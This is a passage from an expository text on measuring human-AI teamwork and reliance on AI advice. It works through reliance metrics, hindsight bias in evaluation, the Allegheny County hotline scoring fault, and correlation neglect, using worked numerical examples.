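Wanting AI to help people is partly a view about what kind of economy to have, and it may be a good one. But employers could still replace people where AI does better even if evaluations didn't test AI on its own, and everyone else would have less warning of where that is likely to happen. The software experiment that Kulveit and colleagues propose avoids this problem by including both human-alone and AI-alone conditions.

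### Time, cost and accountability

A team can outperform both of its members and still not be worth using. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the usual definition of complementarity leaves out the size of the gain and what it took to achieve. Two poor decision-makers can meet the definition by performing slightly better together than either does alone. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. Ferrario and colleagues propose "efficient complementarity", which weighs the improvement against the time and effort it requires.

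The running example counts a miss as ten false alarms. Per 1,000 patients, the person's errors are equivalent to 380 false alarms, and the model's to 350 at its better threshold. Suppose the person working with the model misses 15 cases and raises 170 false alarms, which is equivalent to 320 false alarms. If the person spends two minutes on each patient, the 1,000 patients take about 33 hours. Whether the team is a good use of doctors' time depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If doctors already see every patient, the team reduces harm by the equivalent of 60 false alarms with no extra time. If the hospital would otherwise use the model alone, the reduction is only 30 and takes 33 hours of doctors' time, or more than an hour for each false alarm's worth of harm avoided.

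Shi and colleagues found that some kinds of AI assistance made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues urged researchers to report time, money and the consequences of different errors. They added that a person may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents rare but disastrous mistakes.

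Some systems include a person because somebody has to answer for the decision. If the law requires a doctor or a judge to decide, the AI can't decide alone, so the team should have to beat the person working alone. However, researchers seldom test whether including a person achieves its purpose. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published from 2015 to 2025, found that the studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely measured them.

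One way to measure part of it is to give people work that contains known AI errors and count how many they stop. On one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, people recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of AI assistance, although they were better at recognizing safe plans with assistance. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the change. But a company that keeps a person in charge so that someone is responsible for unsafe actions should check that the person can still spot them.

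## When is overruling the algorithm a mistake?

A person who reviews an AI's advice can improve on it only by overruling it at the right times. Most researchers judge each decision by how the case turned out: rejecting advice that proves right counts as under-reliance, and following advice that proves wrong counts as over-reliance.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, made this measure more precise by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. Someone who agreed with the AI from the start may have ignored it, so only cases where the first answer and the advice differ can reveal reliance. They compute two scores:

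relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers, 10 of which used these scores. Another 10 checked only whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The other two tracked whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

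Neither score alone shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own right answers against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But it also means that participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. Someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored about the same. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which is better evidence that they could tell the two apart.

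A higher overall score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, following more of both kinds of advice raises the score.

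### Judging by hindsight

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and nobody can tell which 10% of its advice is wrong. A person who is less accurate should follow all of it, yet 10% of those decisions will count as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual measure, the lender should have followed the advice on one application and rejected it on the other.

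The measure can also fail to distinguish a good policy from a poor one. Suppose the decisions are yes or no, and the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 42 of 100 cases, and the AI is right on 36 of those.

| When they disagree, the person | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 90% |
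| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The two scores average 50% for both policies, although always following the AI is 15 points more accurate.

Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy. Following the AI is appropriate, in their view, if the person could expect it to do better than they would on their own. Overruling it is then a mistake when the information available at the time favored its advice, regardless of the outcome.

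Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect random errors, and they intend their scores for tasks where the AI's mistakes follow a pattern that people could recognize. That is reasonable, but participants also need a chance to learn the pattern. Participants in the hotel experiment had two practice reviews with feedback and no information about the AI's accuracy. The AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the test reviews so that it was right on only half. A participant who correctly guessed the AI's usual accuracy and followed its advice throughout would have looked badly over-reliant.

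### Relying too much and too little at once

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual measure of reliance. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too little. Yet researchers who count the errors often find that most came from accepting bad advice, which suggests that people followed it too much.

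An invented example shows how both can happen. A radiologist and an AI disagree on 200 of 1,000 scans. The scans they disagree on include 150 sharp ones, and the AI is right on 80% of those. The other 50 are blurred, and the AI is right on only 20% of them. Nothing else about a scan shows whether the radiologist or the AI is right. The radiologist feels less sure on blurred scans, so she follows the AI on 40 of those 50 but only 100 of the 150 sharp ones. Each correct decision earns one point.

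| Policy | Sharp scans, AI followed | Blurred scans, AI followed | Points from the 200 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always follow the AI | 150 | 50 | 130 |
| Best possible use of both | 150 | 0 | 160 |
| Best possible use, following the AI 140 times | 140 | 0 | 154 |
| What she did | 100 | 40 | 106 |

She scores 24 points lower than she would have by always following the AI, so she seems to rely on it too little. But 52 of her 94 errors came from accepting its wrong advice, so she also seems to rely on it too much.

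Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it:

1. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. Hers is 140 out of 200, or 70%.
2. The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and never following it. Here it is 130.
3. The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who knows how often each side is right, given everything visible in the case. That person follows the AI on every sharp scan and no blurred ones, for 160 points. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 75%.
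4. The benchmark at her own reliance level is the best score she could get by following the AI exactly 140 times. She would use all 140 on sharp scans and score 154.
5. Reliance loss is 160 − 154 = 6 points. Discrimination loss, the cost of following the AI on the wrong cases, is 154 − 106 = 48 points.

They then divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 30 points here. This gives a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 1.6. The radiologist follows the AI slightly too rarely, but this accounts for much less of her loss than trusting it on blurred scans.

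Measuring the loss in points also avoids exaggerating harmless deviations. If the person and the AI were equally good on every case, the score would be the same at any level of reliance, and the difference between 40% and 70% reliance on the AI wouldn't matter.

However, a small reliance loss doesn't mean that following the AI more often would gain little. The radiologist would gain 24 points by always following it, without learning anything about blurred scans. Following 75% of the advice is best only for someone who can tell which 75% to follow. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on yes-or-no decisions, a person who can't tell good advice from bad should always follow an AI that is right more than half the time. If the AI is 70% accurate, following a random 70% of its advice gives 58% accuracy, while following all of it gives 70%. Yet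 the paper defines over-reliance as following advice more often than the AI is right, so this person's best policy would count as over-reliance.

An evaluator can get a simpler figure by adding up the results of all the overrides. The radiologist overruled the AI 60 times and was right 18 times and wrong 42 times, so her overrides lost 42 − 18 = 24 points. This total also depends on outcomes, but good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many cases.

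### Three experiments, re-analyzed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the people that even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline of always following the AI, so participants had almost no chance to beat it. Participants did better when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of important words. Their discrimination loss was smaller when they were told the accuracy, while their reliance loss was similar.

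Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. The researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem.

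In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. The two groups were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues report a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss for people who predicted first. This result is less certain than the others because the paper's appendix describes the opposite difference in reliance loss.

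### What the benchmark assumes

The framework needs a record of what the person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed included experiments that asked for a first decision, but people at work often see the AI's advice immediately. Schoeffer and colleagues add that a person may cling to an answer once they have given it, so asking for one can change the behavior under study. Their method needs only the AI's accuracy, the person's final accuracy and how often the two agree, but it can't distinguish following the AI from reaching the same answer independently.

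The framework also assumes that the person and the evaluator judge decisions by the same payoff. If a doctor overrules an AI because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, an evaluator who scores accuracy will count many sensible overrides as mistakes.

The way researchers estimate the benchmark can also reintroduce hindsight. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the experimental data as a complete description of the task. If every review or question has its own text, this is equivalent to assuming that each answer is known in advance. The benchmark is then too high, and some unavoidable errors are counted as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which tends to set the benchmark too low, and report that their conclusions held.

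The benchmark is the best possible score only if the data include everything the person knew. Suppose a worker and an AI disagree on 100 cases that look identical in the data, and the AI is right on 90. An evaluator would conclude that she can get at most 90 right, by always following the AI. But in 10 of the cases she has heard something that makes her doubt its advice, and the AI is right on only 3 of those. If she overrules it on those 10 and follows it on the rest, she gets 94 right. Her three mistaken overrides were also reasonable if she couldn't tell those cases from the seven where she was right.

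### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study private information of this kind in real decisions. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The fault made some scores wrong, usually slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the algorithm was introduced.

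Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same score equally often, whether or not it was wrong. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop cases that the system labeled as mandatory to investigate. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

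The workers investigated many cases with moderate displayed scores and dropped many with high ones, but they had also heard the calls and could look up the correct records. Their extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. An evaluator who had only the displayed scores might have concluded that the workers relied on the algorithm too little.

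This is good evidence that the workers used information missing from the displayed score, but weaker evidence that they protected children better. De-Arteaga and colleagues define an error as a difference from the recalculated score, which could itself be wrong about a child. The decision to offer services is another official's judgment and is made only for cases the workers chose to investigate. The workers were also less successful with scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only in the highest range.

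De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that learning the job before the algorithm arrived helped the workers. People trained with the score from the start might check the records less carefully. Access to more information does not guarantee good overrides either, since the bail judges whose overrides raised misconduct had it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misuse advice without overruling it. Suppose the base rate of an illness is 50%, and a doctor reads a patient's X-ray and estimates an 80% chance that the patient is ill. An AI reads the same X-ray and also estimates 80%. If the doctor treats the AI as an independent second opinion, the combined probability is about 94%, as calculated earlier. But if the AI's estimate only reflects the evidence the doctor has already used, the probability is still 80%. If an operation is justified only above 90%, the doctor will operate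 although neither reading supported it. Schemmer and colleagues' scores would miss this error because they leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is known as correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes advice harmful. In their model, a person estimates a number, and the loss is the squared error. The strength of each source of information is its precision, or one divided by the variance of its errors. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's own evidence, and a that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new has an expected loss of

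1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The first term is the loss if the evidence were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an expected loss of 1/(p + h), and the AI alone has an expected loss of 1/(p + a). The table shows the results when p and h are both 1 and the person already knows 70% of the AI's evidence.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who allows for the overlap |
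|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

The weakest AI provides some new information, and a person who allowed for its overlap with what they already know would benefit from it. The person who double-counts the overlap does worse with this AI than alone and would be right to ignore it. With the middle AI, the same person does better than either the person or the AI would alone, but it would be better to let the strongest AI decide.

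Amin and colleagues prove that advice never harms this person if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, advice helps only if a is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in the example. An AI's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a particular person should listen to it.

These results are mathematical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real workplaces to future research. Their model also assumes that people judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Someone who gave the AI's advice less weight than its accuracy deserved would double-count less, so distrust that looks unjustified could partly protect them from this error. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already knows.
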